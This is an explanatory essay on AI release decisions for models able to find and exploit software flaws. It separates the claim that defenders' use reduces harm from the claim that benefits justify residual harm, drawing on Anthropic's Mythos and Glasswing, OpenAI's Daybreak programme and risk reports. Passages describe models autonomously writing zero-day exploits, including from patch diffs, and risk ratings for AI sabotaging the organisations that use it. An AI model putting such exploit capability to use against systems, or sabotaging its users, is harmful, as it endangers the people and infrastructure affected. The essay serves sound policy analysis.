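# Two arguments for releasing a dangerous AI model: that it strengthens defenders, and that its benefits justify the harm

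## The two claims in one worked example

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about who may use its model, in what form, and under what restrictions. For most models the choice is largely commercial, but it becomes a safety question when the model could help people do serious harm, such as by breaking into computer systems or working on biological weapons. Developers who release such a model often point out that it also helps people trying to stop attacks, such as security teams and the programmers who maintain widely used software.

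That remark can support two different conclusions. One is the *hardening claim*, that defenders' use of a model lowers the harm its release causes. In security, "hardening" means making systems harder to attack, for instance by finding and repairing flaws before attackers use them. The other is the *offset claim*, that a model's benefits justify accepting the harm that remains. The hardening claim is a prediction about how much harm there will be, whereas a developer can make the offset claim while conceding all of the harm. People easily switch between the two because they can describe a prevented attack either as harm avoided or as a benefit gained.

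### What a developer can release, and to whom

A model can be released to different degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud service or API (which lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a similar scale in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that more than 100 experts helped produce.

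For safety, the largest step on the scale is from hosting a model to letting people download it. A hosted model runs under its provider's control, so the provider can watch how people use it, block accounts and correct faults for everyone at once. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine what it does, can run a private copy. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall those copies and that users can remove their built-in protections.

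A *general release* makes a model available to the public, either as a hosted service or as downloadable weights. *Defender-only access* gives a model, or its restricted abilities, only to vetted security teams and software maintainers. In April 2026, Anthropic chose defender-only access for Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to make that model generally available.

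A developer can also release a model both publicly and by application. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. So anyone who argues that "the release" helps defenders needs to specify which release they mean, since a security team with access to Mythos may gain nothing from Fable being public.

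### Why the same ability serves attackers and defenders

Nearly all software has flaws, and some let an outsider crash a machine, steal data or take control. Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can repair or exploit it.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the search works. The Anthropic team put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It then either reported that it had found nothing or produced a bug report with steps to reproduce the flaw and a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker could use the flaw. One of these searches found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security,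 that let an attacker remotely crash machines running it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who repaired it. A criminal with the same model could have obtained this report by running the same search.

Security researchers call a flaw of this kind a *zero-day* because the people who could repair it do not know it exists and have had zero days to fix it. Once someone finds the flaw, an attacker needs a working exploit and at least one target that is still vulnerable. Defenders have to confirm the report, write and test a repair (a "patch"), and then get the owners of the affected machines to install it. *Patch coverage* is the share of affected systems that have the patch installed. While coverage is low, a published patch can help attackers, who can study it to locate the flaw.

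Carlini and colleagues report that they never trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. Its hacking abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and the improvements that made it better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. The team is somewhat reassured by the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The team expects language models to eventually become one too, but concedes that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. Bengio and colleagues consider the balance between attackers and defenders uncertain and partly dependent on developers' choices about access.

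A release decision should depend on how much the model changes. *Uplift* is the improvement a model makes in what an attacker or a defender can do, compared with the tools they already have. In one of the Anthropic tests, the company's earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. That is a great deal of uplift on this task for an attacker who previously had only Opus 4.6, but almost none for one who already has a model as good as Mythos Preview. Similarly, *marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to what other available models and tools already make possible.

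### The example

The figures that follow are invented to keep the two claims separate and are not estimates for any real model.

Suppose attacks will cause 100 units of harm a year if the developer does not release its model. A unit can be any common measure of harm, such as a million dollars of damage. The 100 units include attacks carried out with other companies' models, so any harm the release adds to them is marginal risk.

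Now suppose the developer makes a general release. Attackers use the model to cause 30 more units of harm a year. Defenders use it to find and repair flaws, which prevents 12. Yearly harm is then 100 + 30 − 12 = 118. People also use the model for medical research, teaching, ordinary programming and much else, and these other benefits are worth 40 units. Two lines of arithmetic cover the case:

> change in harm = attackers' uplift − harm prevented by defenders
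>
> net value = other benefits − change in harm

"Attackers' uplift" here means the extra harm their improved abilities cause, so it is in the same units as everything else. The change in harm is 30 − 12 = 18, and the net value is 40 − 18 = 22.

Hardening has worked in the sense that it has cut the increase in yearly harm from 30 units to 18, but yearly harm has still risen from 100 units to 118. A developer could truthfully announce that defenders had prevented 12 units of harm with its model. That figure comes from comparing the actual release with an imaginary one in which attackers used the model and defenders did not. But the developer's actual choice was between releasing the model and not releasing it, and releasing it added 18 units of harm a year.

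If defenders prevent 35 units instead of 12, yearly harm is 100 + 30 − 35 = 95, which is lower than it would have been without the release. The benefits then have no increase in total harm to justify, and the other 40 units are an additional gain. In this example, hardening reduces total harm only when defenders prevent more than the 30 units that attackers add. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of release, uses a similar relation as a central part of its model, in which defenders' welfare depends on the gap between their AI capability and the attackers', not on the absolute level.

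Varying the figures further shows that either claim can hold without the other.

| Invented case | Attackers' uplift | Harm prevented by defenders | Change in harm | Yearly harm | Other benefits | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 30 | 12 | +18 | 118 | 40 | +22 |
| Strong hardening | 30 | 35 | −5 | 95 | 40 | +45 |
| No hardening | 30 | 0 | +30 | 130 | 40 | +10 |
| Small other benefits | 30 | 12 | +18 | 118 | 10 | −8 |

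Even without hardening, the benefits exceed the harm, so a developer could defend the release on the offset claim alone. But the release is a net loss if its other benefits are small, even though defenders prevent as much harm as in the main example.

*Residual risk* is the expected harm left after counting all protective measures. In the main example, it is 118 units a year for society as a whole, of which the release accounts for 18. Some developers and regulators set a *risk limit*, a level of risk above which they will not allow a release. Suppose the limit is 110 units a year. The main example would exceed this limit even if the other benefits were worth 400 units instead of 40, because those benefits don't reduce the harm. Strong hardening would bring the harm down to 95 units a year, which is within the limit.

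### Counting the same prevention twice

Two calculations correctly give the net value of 22. One subtracts the defenders' 12 units from the 30 units of harm, which gives 40 − 18. The other adds them to the 40 units of benefit, which gives 52 − 30. The results match because each calculation counts the defenders' work once.

It is a mistake to count the 12 units of prevented harm both as a benefit and as a reduction in harm. Someone who lists 52 units of benefit and then subtracts only 18 units of harm gets 34, which is 12 too high.

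This mistake is easy to make when different people write different parts of an assessment. A security team lowers its estimate of harm to allow for what defenders will do with the model, and a policy team lists "stronger cyber defence" among the benefits. Neither team has made an error on its own, but when someone subtracts one total from the other, the defensive benefit is counted twice.

In the main example, the mistake makes a good result look better, but in other cases it reverses the answer. If the other benefits are 10 units, the correct net value is 10 − 18 = −8, so the release does more harm than good. Counting the 12 twice gives 22 − 18 = +4, which makes the release appear worthwhile. With the example's other figures held fixed, this reversal happens whenever the other benefits are between 6 and 18 units. The error therefore matters most in close cases, and it can reverse a wider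 range of cases when defenders prevent more harm.

The remedy is to count the prevented harm only once, either as a reduction in harm or as a benefit. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey 2026), a formal welfare model of release, puts defence in the harm term and keeps a separate flow for gains such as privacy and competition. Defenders' work can also be counted as a benefit, provided that the harm it is weighed against is the full 30. Anthropic described it as a benefit in June 2026, when it cited Project Glasswing as a beginning of the "profound good" its models could do.

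Defenders can also benefit in ways other than preventing harm. If a hospital uses the model to complete its yearly security audit in a week instead of two months, it saves money even if nobody would have attacked it. That saving belongs among the other benefits. A gain to defenders should be counted there only if it hasn't already been used to lower the estimate of harm.

### Hardening is different from safeguards

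*Safeguards* are measures on the model itself that stop misuse. A model may refuse a request to write malicious software, a classifier (a second program that screens requests and answers) may block it, or the developer may check who is behind an account. Hardening strengthens the systems that attackers want to break into. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction when they define "defensive technologies" as those that reduce the risks of another technology without modifying it.

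Safeguards and hardening both lower residual risk, the first by reducing attackers' uplift and the second by increasing the harm that defenders prevent. Suppose safeguards cut the attackers' 30 units to 20. If defenders still prevented 12, the net increase in harm would fall from 18 to 8. A developer could fairly credit its safeguards for this, but the improvement would be no evidence for the hardening claim, because defenders would have prevented no more harm than before.

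In practice, safeguards often hinder defenders too, because a request to test one's own network can look much like a request to attack someone else's. Suppose the same safeguards also block enough legitimate work to reduce the defenders' 12 units to 8. The change in harm is then 20 − 8 = 12, which is still better than the 18 without safeguards. If clumsier safeguards took only 3 units from attackers and 5 from defenders, the change would be 27 − 7 = 20, and the release would do more harm with the safeguards than without them.

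This is one reason developers relax safeguards for users they have vetted. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes such a verification programme and a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. The fund supports hardening in the strict sense because it pays for repairs, whereas the programme changes what the model will do for vetted users.

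A safeguard on one model doesn't stop an attacker who uses another, and a determined user can remove it if the model's weights are downloadable. A repair stops every attacker from exploiting the flaw it fixes, whatever model they use, but only on machines where it is installed.

### What could show each claim to be wrong

The hardening claim is a causal claim about how the release changes harm. Its modest form is that defenders' use of the model makes the increase in harm smaller. This is true if their use prevents some harm that would not have been prevented otherwise. It is false if defenders could have stopped the same attacks with the tools they already had, or if they find flaws and nobody installs the repairs. The stronger form is that the release lowers harm overall, which is also false if attackers add more harm than defenders prevent. This form is much harder to establish, and a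 developer who has evidence only for the modest form has not shown that the release makes anyone safer than they would be without it.

Counting the flaws a model finds cannot settle either version, because the 12 units in the example measure harm from attacks. A flaw contributes nothing to them if no attacker would ever have used it, or if it remains open. When Carlini and colleagues published in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the team had found, so most of the discoveries had yet to protect anyone.

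The offset claim is about net value, so different facts could undermine it. The other benefits may be smaller than the developer supposes, perhaps because people could get most of them from models already on the market. Benefits, like risks, should be counted only if the release adds them. If 30 of the 40 units would have arrived anyway, the release adds only 10, and the main example becomes the losing case in the table's last row. The harm may also be larger than expected. Evidence about hardening matters here because each unit of harm that defenders fail to prevent is one more that the benefits have to offset.

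Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires its risk reports to address the two questions separately. The reports must analyse the risk that remains after mitigations, and explain whether and why the company believes the benefits justify the risks it has identified.

Facts alone cannot answer the second of those questions. Attackers' uplift and prevented harm both concern harm from attacks, so subtracting one from the other is fairly simple in principle. To subtract harm from benefits, someone has to decide how much hospital disruption is acceptable in exchange for faster medical research, and whether a gain to one group can make up for a loss to another. Two people could agree on every figure in the example, including the net value of 22, and still disagree about whether the developer was entitled to release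 the model.

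## The case that defenders' use makes a release less harmful

The hardening claim is older than language models. Around 2000, security researchers disagreed about whether to publish details of software flaws and tools that exploit them. Publication clearly helped attackers, but its supporters thought it helped defenders more because it got flaws repaired. AI developers have since adopted much of that argument, including its weak points.

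### The dispute over publishing flaws

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2007), in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, defended full disclosure, which means publishing every detail of a flaw. Keeping a flaw secret makes people safer only if attackers cannot find it themselves and the software company repairs it anyway, and Schneier considered both assumptions false. A flaw hurts a company's customers much more than the company, so companies treated flaws as a public relations problem. They ignored private reports and sometimes threatened to sue. If researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, companies called it "theoretical". In Schneier's account, companies repaired flaws routinely only because researchers published the full details.

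Others thought full disclosure did too much harm. At the Black Hat security conference, the researcher Marcus Ranum argued that it mainly encouraged "armies of script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run tools that other people have written. According to a ComputerWorld report carried by Linux Today, Ranum complained that disclosures gave such people point-and-click tools for taking down websites. In 2001 a writer on the mailing list Information Security News described the dispute as being over whether to shorten the "window of exposure" by limiting who knows about a flaw or by publishing it to force a quick repair.

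The compromise was "responsible disclosure", in which a researcher tells the company about a flaw privately and publishes it later. The usual deadline is now 90 days. *The Oracle's Gambit* explains that this protects people only if attackers do not already know about the flaw, the company can patch it before attackers find it independently, and users have time to update before attackers can turn the patch into an exploit.

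These ideas reached AI in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 and called the staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure. OpenAI's critics drew on the same dispute. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how the team behind Grover, a model built to produce fake news for research, justified publishing it by arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat.

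Shevlane and Dafoe thought the argument, borrowed from software security, fitted AI badly. A software patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and installs automatically over the internet. No such patch exists for people's trust in familiar voices, which criminals had exploited by faking a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

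Their objection has less force against a model that finds software flaws, because the repairs are again to software, so the hardening claim is strongest in cybersecurity. But releasing such a model still differs from publishing a flaw, because defenders don't yet know exactly what to repair. They have to search for flaws first, and the model makes attackers better at searching too.

### Why Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview first

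Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. In testing, the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these abilities as the main reason for withholding the model from the public, and a footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require withholding it. So the decision was a judgement about how attackers and defenders would use the model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

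Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 partners, whose access terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised partners as much as $100 million worth of free model use, and gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software. In June it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the new group as having stronger coverage of the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. The company chose partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

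Mosk (2026) points out in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Anthropic's existing terms also excluded companies controlled from China or Russia, and that independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' software got no access. In October Anthropic announced that it would move Glasswing's members into one tier of a larger programme for vetted security professionals.

Anthropic's main reason for the project was that time was short. In June it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those developers might release them without safeguards against misuse. It also admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had safeguards good enough for a general release. In the meantime, it wanted to give defenders what Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls "a head start". In May Anthropic had called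 this an "asymmetric advantage" for the most systemically important defenders, and by June it was hoping for a "permanent advantage".

The hope that defenders will gain a permanent advantage depends on a long-run prediction. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to direct their resources more efficiently than attackers and to use models to remove flaws before new code ships. They warn that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless", and say the initial restriction is meant to secure the most important systems before similar models spread.

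A developer can argue that rivals will soon build a dangerous model anyway, so releasing its own does little extra harm. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that reasoning for research papers and advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Anthropic instead used the prediction as a reason to withhold Mythos Preview and hurry the repairs.

### What a head start is worth

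*The Oracle's Gambit* gives a simple way to calculate the value of a head start. Its defender has to complete every step from finding a flaw to getting users to install the patch. The attacker needs only a working exploit, and can build one either by finding the flaw independently or by comparing the patched program with the old version. In each round of the game, an attacker with a working exploit causes

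> harm = full damage × (1 − patch coverage)

Coverage is zero until the patch ships and then grows steadily. Suppose, for illustration, that a round is a week, coverage rises by 10 percentage points a week, and the exploit would do one unit of damage a week if no machines were patched. Total damage then depends heavily on whether attackers finish the exploit before defenders finish the patch.

| When the attacker has a working exploit | Harm before the patch ships | Harm afterwards | Total |
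|---|---|---|---|
| Five weeks before the patch ships | 5.0 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| The week the patch ships | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Five weeks after the patch ships | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A difference of ten weeks removes about 86% of the harm from this flaw. If both sides receive the same model on the same day, they may both work faster, but the defender still has more steps to complete. Giving defenders the model first lets them finish some of those steps while attackers are still using older tools. The paper's numerical results depend on abilities estimated by a panel of language models, so they support a head start less strongly than the fact that defenders have more steps to complete.

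### OpenAI's case in August 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in its then-unreleased model Astra. Under the company's risk framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes stricter security around the model and a pause on internal work that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. The company also stated its version of the hardening claim, that such models "should help defenders identify and address vulnerabilities before attackers do".

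Three days later OpenAI offered vetted defenders a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* linked the timing to the delay of Astra. OpenAI argued in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare" because attackers would increasingly use AI, sometimes in fully autonomous attacks. It aimed to equip trusted defenders before attackers could use such abilities at scale.

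The programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to do specialised security work and to refuse less of it. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, compared with 1.5% for ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for the Blue version.

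Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a different kind of head start, a more capable model than anyone outside could use. Much of what Daybreak Red offers is a model that will do work the public version refuses. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on some tests of skill, but Sol did best on a harder exploit-building test under that test's standard conditions. An attacker who got round Sol's safeguards would therefore remove a large part of the defenders' lead, whereas getting round a public model's safeguards would not have given an attacker access to Mythos Preview.

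OpenAI admitted that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks of misuse and misaligned behaviour. It accepted those risks because it considered wide access for defenders "crucial". To limit them, it relied on identity checks, monitoring and legal undertakings. It also let security firms such as Accenture and Cisco use the models on their customers' behalf without handing the models over to those customers, which could help organisations without their own specialists.

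The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on advanced AI, reports the Centre's position that defenders must adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do, and that AI can ultimately be a net positive for security.

### The conditions the claim depends on

Mosk points out that finding a flaw is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. Rescorla worked out a strict version of this condition in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, long before AI could search for flaws.

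Rescorla imagined a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. Reporting it leads to a patch, but the patch also tells attackers where to look, and they break into machines whose owners have not installed it. Rescorla called the cost of those attacks C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may never be any attacks. But if an attacker finds the flaw, there will be a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, before the flaw becomes public and C_pub follows anyway. With p as the chance that an attacker finds it, reporting the flaw lowers the expected harm only if

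> p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks would do 2 units of damage and public ones 10, p has to be above 10/12, or about 83%. Rescorla thought secret attacks would usually be smaller than public ones, which makes the condition hard to meet.

Capable models change both sides of this inequality. They increase p because many attackers can cheaply search the same code, perhaps with the same model the defenders used. But they can also increase C_pub. Carlini and colleagues showed that Mythos Preview, given a public flaw's identifier and the matching code change, could write an exploit without help. The same job used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

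This is why Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months matters. If attackers will soon have similar models, they could find most of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds. But if they won't have such models for years, many of those flaws might have stayed hidden, and publishing the patches would expose users who update slowly to attacks they would not otherwise have faced.

Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. OpenAI writes in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), "A vulnerability report does not protect an organization." When Mozilla announced that Mythos Preview had helped it find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly. A browser that updates itself comes close to meeting that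 condition, but volunteer maintainers may not. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools makes them hard to adopt where reliability is essential, which is a further difficulty for hospitals and power companies. Attackers can use unreliable tools, since one that fails nine times out of ten can still get them into a system.

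The benefit also depends on which systems defenders repair, since one repair to shared code could prevent more harm than a thousand repairs to programs that few people use. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly impersonate a bank's website. wolfSSL's developers have fixed the flaw, which can protect even companies that have never used the model, although devices still need the new version. Anthropic follows the same reasoning when it chooses partners by the number of people an attack could reach.

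Even a well-chosen repair achieves little if attackers can use another flaw. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives the most optimistic answer, which is that "The defects are finite". It argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one flaw and could spend months of expert work looking for one that automated tools had missed. Mythos Preview could find every category of flaw that Mozilla had seen human experts find. If machines can find whatever people can, defenders can search everything, and attackers gain nothing from their months of work. Mozilla adds in a footnote that greater use of AI in programming could make code too complex for people to understand. Bugs might then become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them.

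Rescorla tested whether the supply of flaws shrinks. If a program starts with N flaws and people find them in random order, the rate of discovery should fall over time as N × b × e^(−bt), where t is time and b measures how quickly people find flaws. But the older data could not rule out a constant rate, which would mean a supply so large that repairs barely reduced it. An attacker would then also be unlikely to find the particular flaw that a defender had repaired, so the claim would fail on two of its conditions.

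The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws in random order may not hold when both use the same model, since they could well find the same flaws first. Repairs would then help against attackers with that model even if the total number of flaws were enormous. They would protect much less against a stronger model that finds different flaws, so defenders would need another head start with each new generation of models.

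Attackers can also steal passwords or deceive staff without exploiting a software flaw. Patches cannot prevent this, but models may help in other ways. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

### Which attacks a repair prevents

The bank's success shows that the hardening claim is ambiguous. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the fraudster used Mythos Preview, and the attempt would presumably have happened even if the model had never existed. Stopping it was a benefit of the model, but it did not reduce any harm caused by the model's release. Defenders do reduce that harm when they repair a flaw before attackers can exploit it, if the attackers could not have found the flaw without the release.

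In the invented example, attacks cause 100 units of harm a year without the release, attackers use the released model to add 30, and defenders prevent 12. Suppose 7 of those 12 units would have come from attacks that the release made possible, and 5 from attacks that would have happened anyway. The release's own harm falls from 30 to 23, and the harm from other attacks falls from 100 to 95. Total yearly harm is still 118, which is 18 more than without the release.

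A developer could report 23, the harm people do with the model, or 18, the change in total harm after subtracting the 5 units of protection. Someone hurt in an attack that used the model gains nothing from protection that went to others, so a developer who reports only the 18 has already offset a harm to some people with a benefit to others.

Repairs alone can undo at most the 30 units of harm that the release adds, which would bring yearly harm back to 100. In the strong hardening case, where defenders prevent 35 units, at least 5 of those units must come from attacks that would have happened without the release. So a developer who says that a release makes the world safer overall is always relying partly on a benefit.

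Repairing one flaw can both reduce the harm a release causes and prevent harm that would have happened without it. Suppose a skilled criminal group would have used a flaw to cause 2 units of harm without the release, and the release would let less skilled attackers cause 3 more through the same flaw. Repairing it prevents all 5 units. Preventing the 3 makes the release less harmful, and preventing the other 2 is an additional benefit. This happens whenever attackers would have used a flaw anyway and the release would have let them do more damage with it.

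Many of Glasswing's repairs probably belong in this category, but only because Anthropic later put its Fable models on general release. While Mythos Preview remained restricted, there was no public release whose harm the repairs could reduce, so they mainly protected people from existing attackers and from rivals' future models. Once Fable was public, the same repairs also protected people from attackers who might have used it to exploit those flaws. How much of that protection counts as reducing Fable's own harm depends on when rivals' models would have exposed the same flaws. If another company's model would have exposed a flaw ten months after Fable's release, the repair reduces harm from Fable for those ten months, and after that it also prevents attacks that would have happened without Fable.

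## The case that benefits can justify the harm that remains

Defenders are unlikely to prevent all the harm that a release adds. In the invented example, 18 extra units of harm remain each year, and the developer has to argue that the model's other benefits, worth 40 units, justify them. People make the same kind of argument when they approve a drug with side effects or raise a speed limit. It can be a good argument, but its strength depends on how well the developer knows the size of the benefits.

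### What people lose when a developer withholds a model

Almost every useful technology harms someone. Cars kill pedestrians, and the encryption that protects bank customers also hides criminals' messages. A rule against adding any harm would have kept both off the market, so a critic of a release needs a stronger objection than that some people will misuse the model.

Withholding a model harms people too. If the developer in the example keeps its model private, it avoids 18 units of harm but deprives everyone else of 40 units of benefit, which may include treatments that researchers would have found sooner. The people who lose out are hard to identify. A hospital knows when an attack has shut down its computers, but a patient who dies before a treatment exists never learns that a model might have brought it forward. The economist Sam Peltzman similarly argued in 1973 that the stricter American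 drug rules of 1962 had harmed patients more by keeping good drugs away than they had helped them by keeping out useless ones.

In October 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI (quoted in Linford, 2026, *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*). He also expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with it, according to International Business Times' *Sam Altman Says People Must Accept AI's 'Bad Things'* (2026). Even if that is true of AI as a whole, a particular release could do more harm than good if it mainly added an ability that attackers wanted.

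The same reasoning applies to safeguards, which block useful work as well as misuse. In February 2026 Anthropic was using classifiers to stop people with few resources from making known biological and chemical weapons. It had not extended them to every request that might help an expert team develop new weapons. In its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month, Anthropic explained that wider blocking could hold back valuable research in the life sciences. It was unsure whether any way of making the risk from expert teams very low would do society more good than harm. This is an unusually direct use of the offset claim, because it weighs one named benefit against one named risk. But Anthropic did not estimate how much research would be lost or how much risk wider blocking would remove. By the summer it had put much broader classifiers on its public model, Fable 5.

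A developer can also release a model later instead of never. In the example, release brings a net gain of 22 units a year. Suppose the developer waits two months and uses the time to build safeguards that cut the increase in harm from 18 units a year to 8. The delay loses a sixth of the yearly gain, about 3.7 units, but the safeguards then prevent 10 units of harm a year, which makes up for the loss in less than five months. Anthropic did something similar with its Mythos models, holding back general release until Fable 5's safeguards were ready, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is. The losses caused by withholding a model are therefore a much stronger objection to a permanent refusal than to a short delay.

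### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic has written the offset claim into its rules. One stated aim of its Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026) is to ensure that the benefits of the company's models outweigh their harms for the world at large. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report in which it assesses the remaining risk, first for each kind of catastrophe and then overall, and then weighs that risk against the benefits in a "risk-benefit determination". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy, normally make the final decision.

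Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. Such a standard leaves little room for arguments about benefits, because a company whose model fails to meet it has to add protections or stop.

Anthropic gave up the promise because the total risk depends on several developers. If a careful company paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry separately from its own plans, and says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

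Suppose a new model would make 60 units of harm possible if no similar models existed, and rivals' models already make 50 of those units possible. The marginal risk of releasing it is 10. Under the old promise, Anthropic had to ask whether 60 was acceptable. Under the present policy, it must still acknowledge a significant absolute risk, but it can release the model on the grounds that the model adds only 10 and that its benefits outweigh that added harm.

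The policy requires more if Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and defends going ahead partly because its own contribution is small. The company must then compare its models and protections with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also analyse the benefits of keeping its existing models or building stronger ones, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive's approval is not enough, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, must also approve the report.

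These extra requirements are sensible because arguments from marginal risk can mislead a whole industry. If six developers have similar models, each can truthfully say that its own adds little to what the other five make possible. All six may then release them even if they agree that the total risk is too high. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, which addresses this problem. Anthropic follows this advice in part by also considering, in its February report, how high the risk would be if every developer had models and practices like its own.

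The old promise also remains in a conditional form. If Anthropic has a model that can largely automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must match their protections. In both cases, Anthropic can no longer argue that holding back would only let a less careful developer take the lead.

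### What the Risk Reports count as benefits

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the new policy in February 2026 and its second on 14 August. The August ratings come from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

| Risk of catastrophe from | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems sabotaging the organisations that use them | Very low but not negligible | Low |
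| AI automating research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The February determination is two sentences long. Having judged the risks low, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because they kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. In the preceding four pages, Anthropic describes these as putting extra effort into uses such as life sciences, education and healthcare, developing safety practices that other companies can afford to copy, and informing governments and the public about what AI can do.

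Anthropic gives numbers for few of these benefits. It mentions discounts of 70 to 75% for nonprofit organisations, and more than 10,000 scientists who had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days. These figures measure price and usage, not how much more the nonprofits achieved or whether the scientists discovered anything they would otherwise have missed. Anthropic does at least limit the discussion to its impact beyond that of the industry as a whole. It also concedes that its argument will have to rely more on this part of the report if risks rise.

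Most of the benefits come from the company's existence rather than from any particular model. Anthropic could still advise governments and publish safety research if it withheld one model, so those activities justify a release only if the company needs that release to stay among the leading developers. It did not lose that position after a single delay. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April and still raised more than $81 billion in a November share sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Repeated delays might have a larger effect, but the February report does not estimate it.

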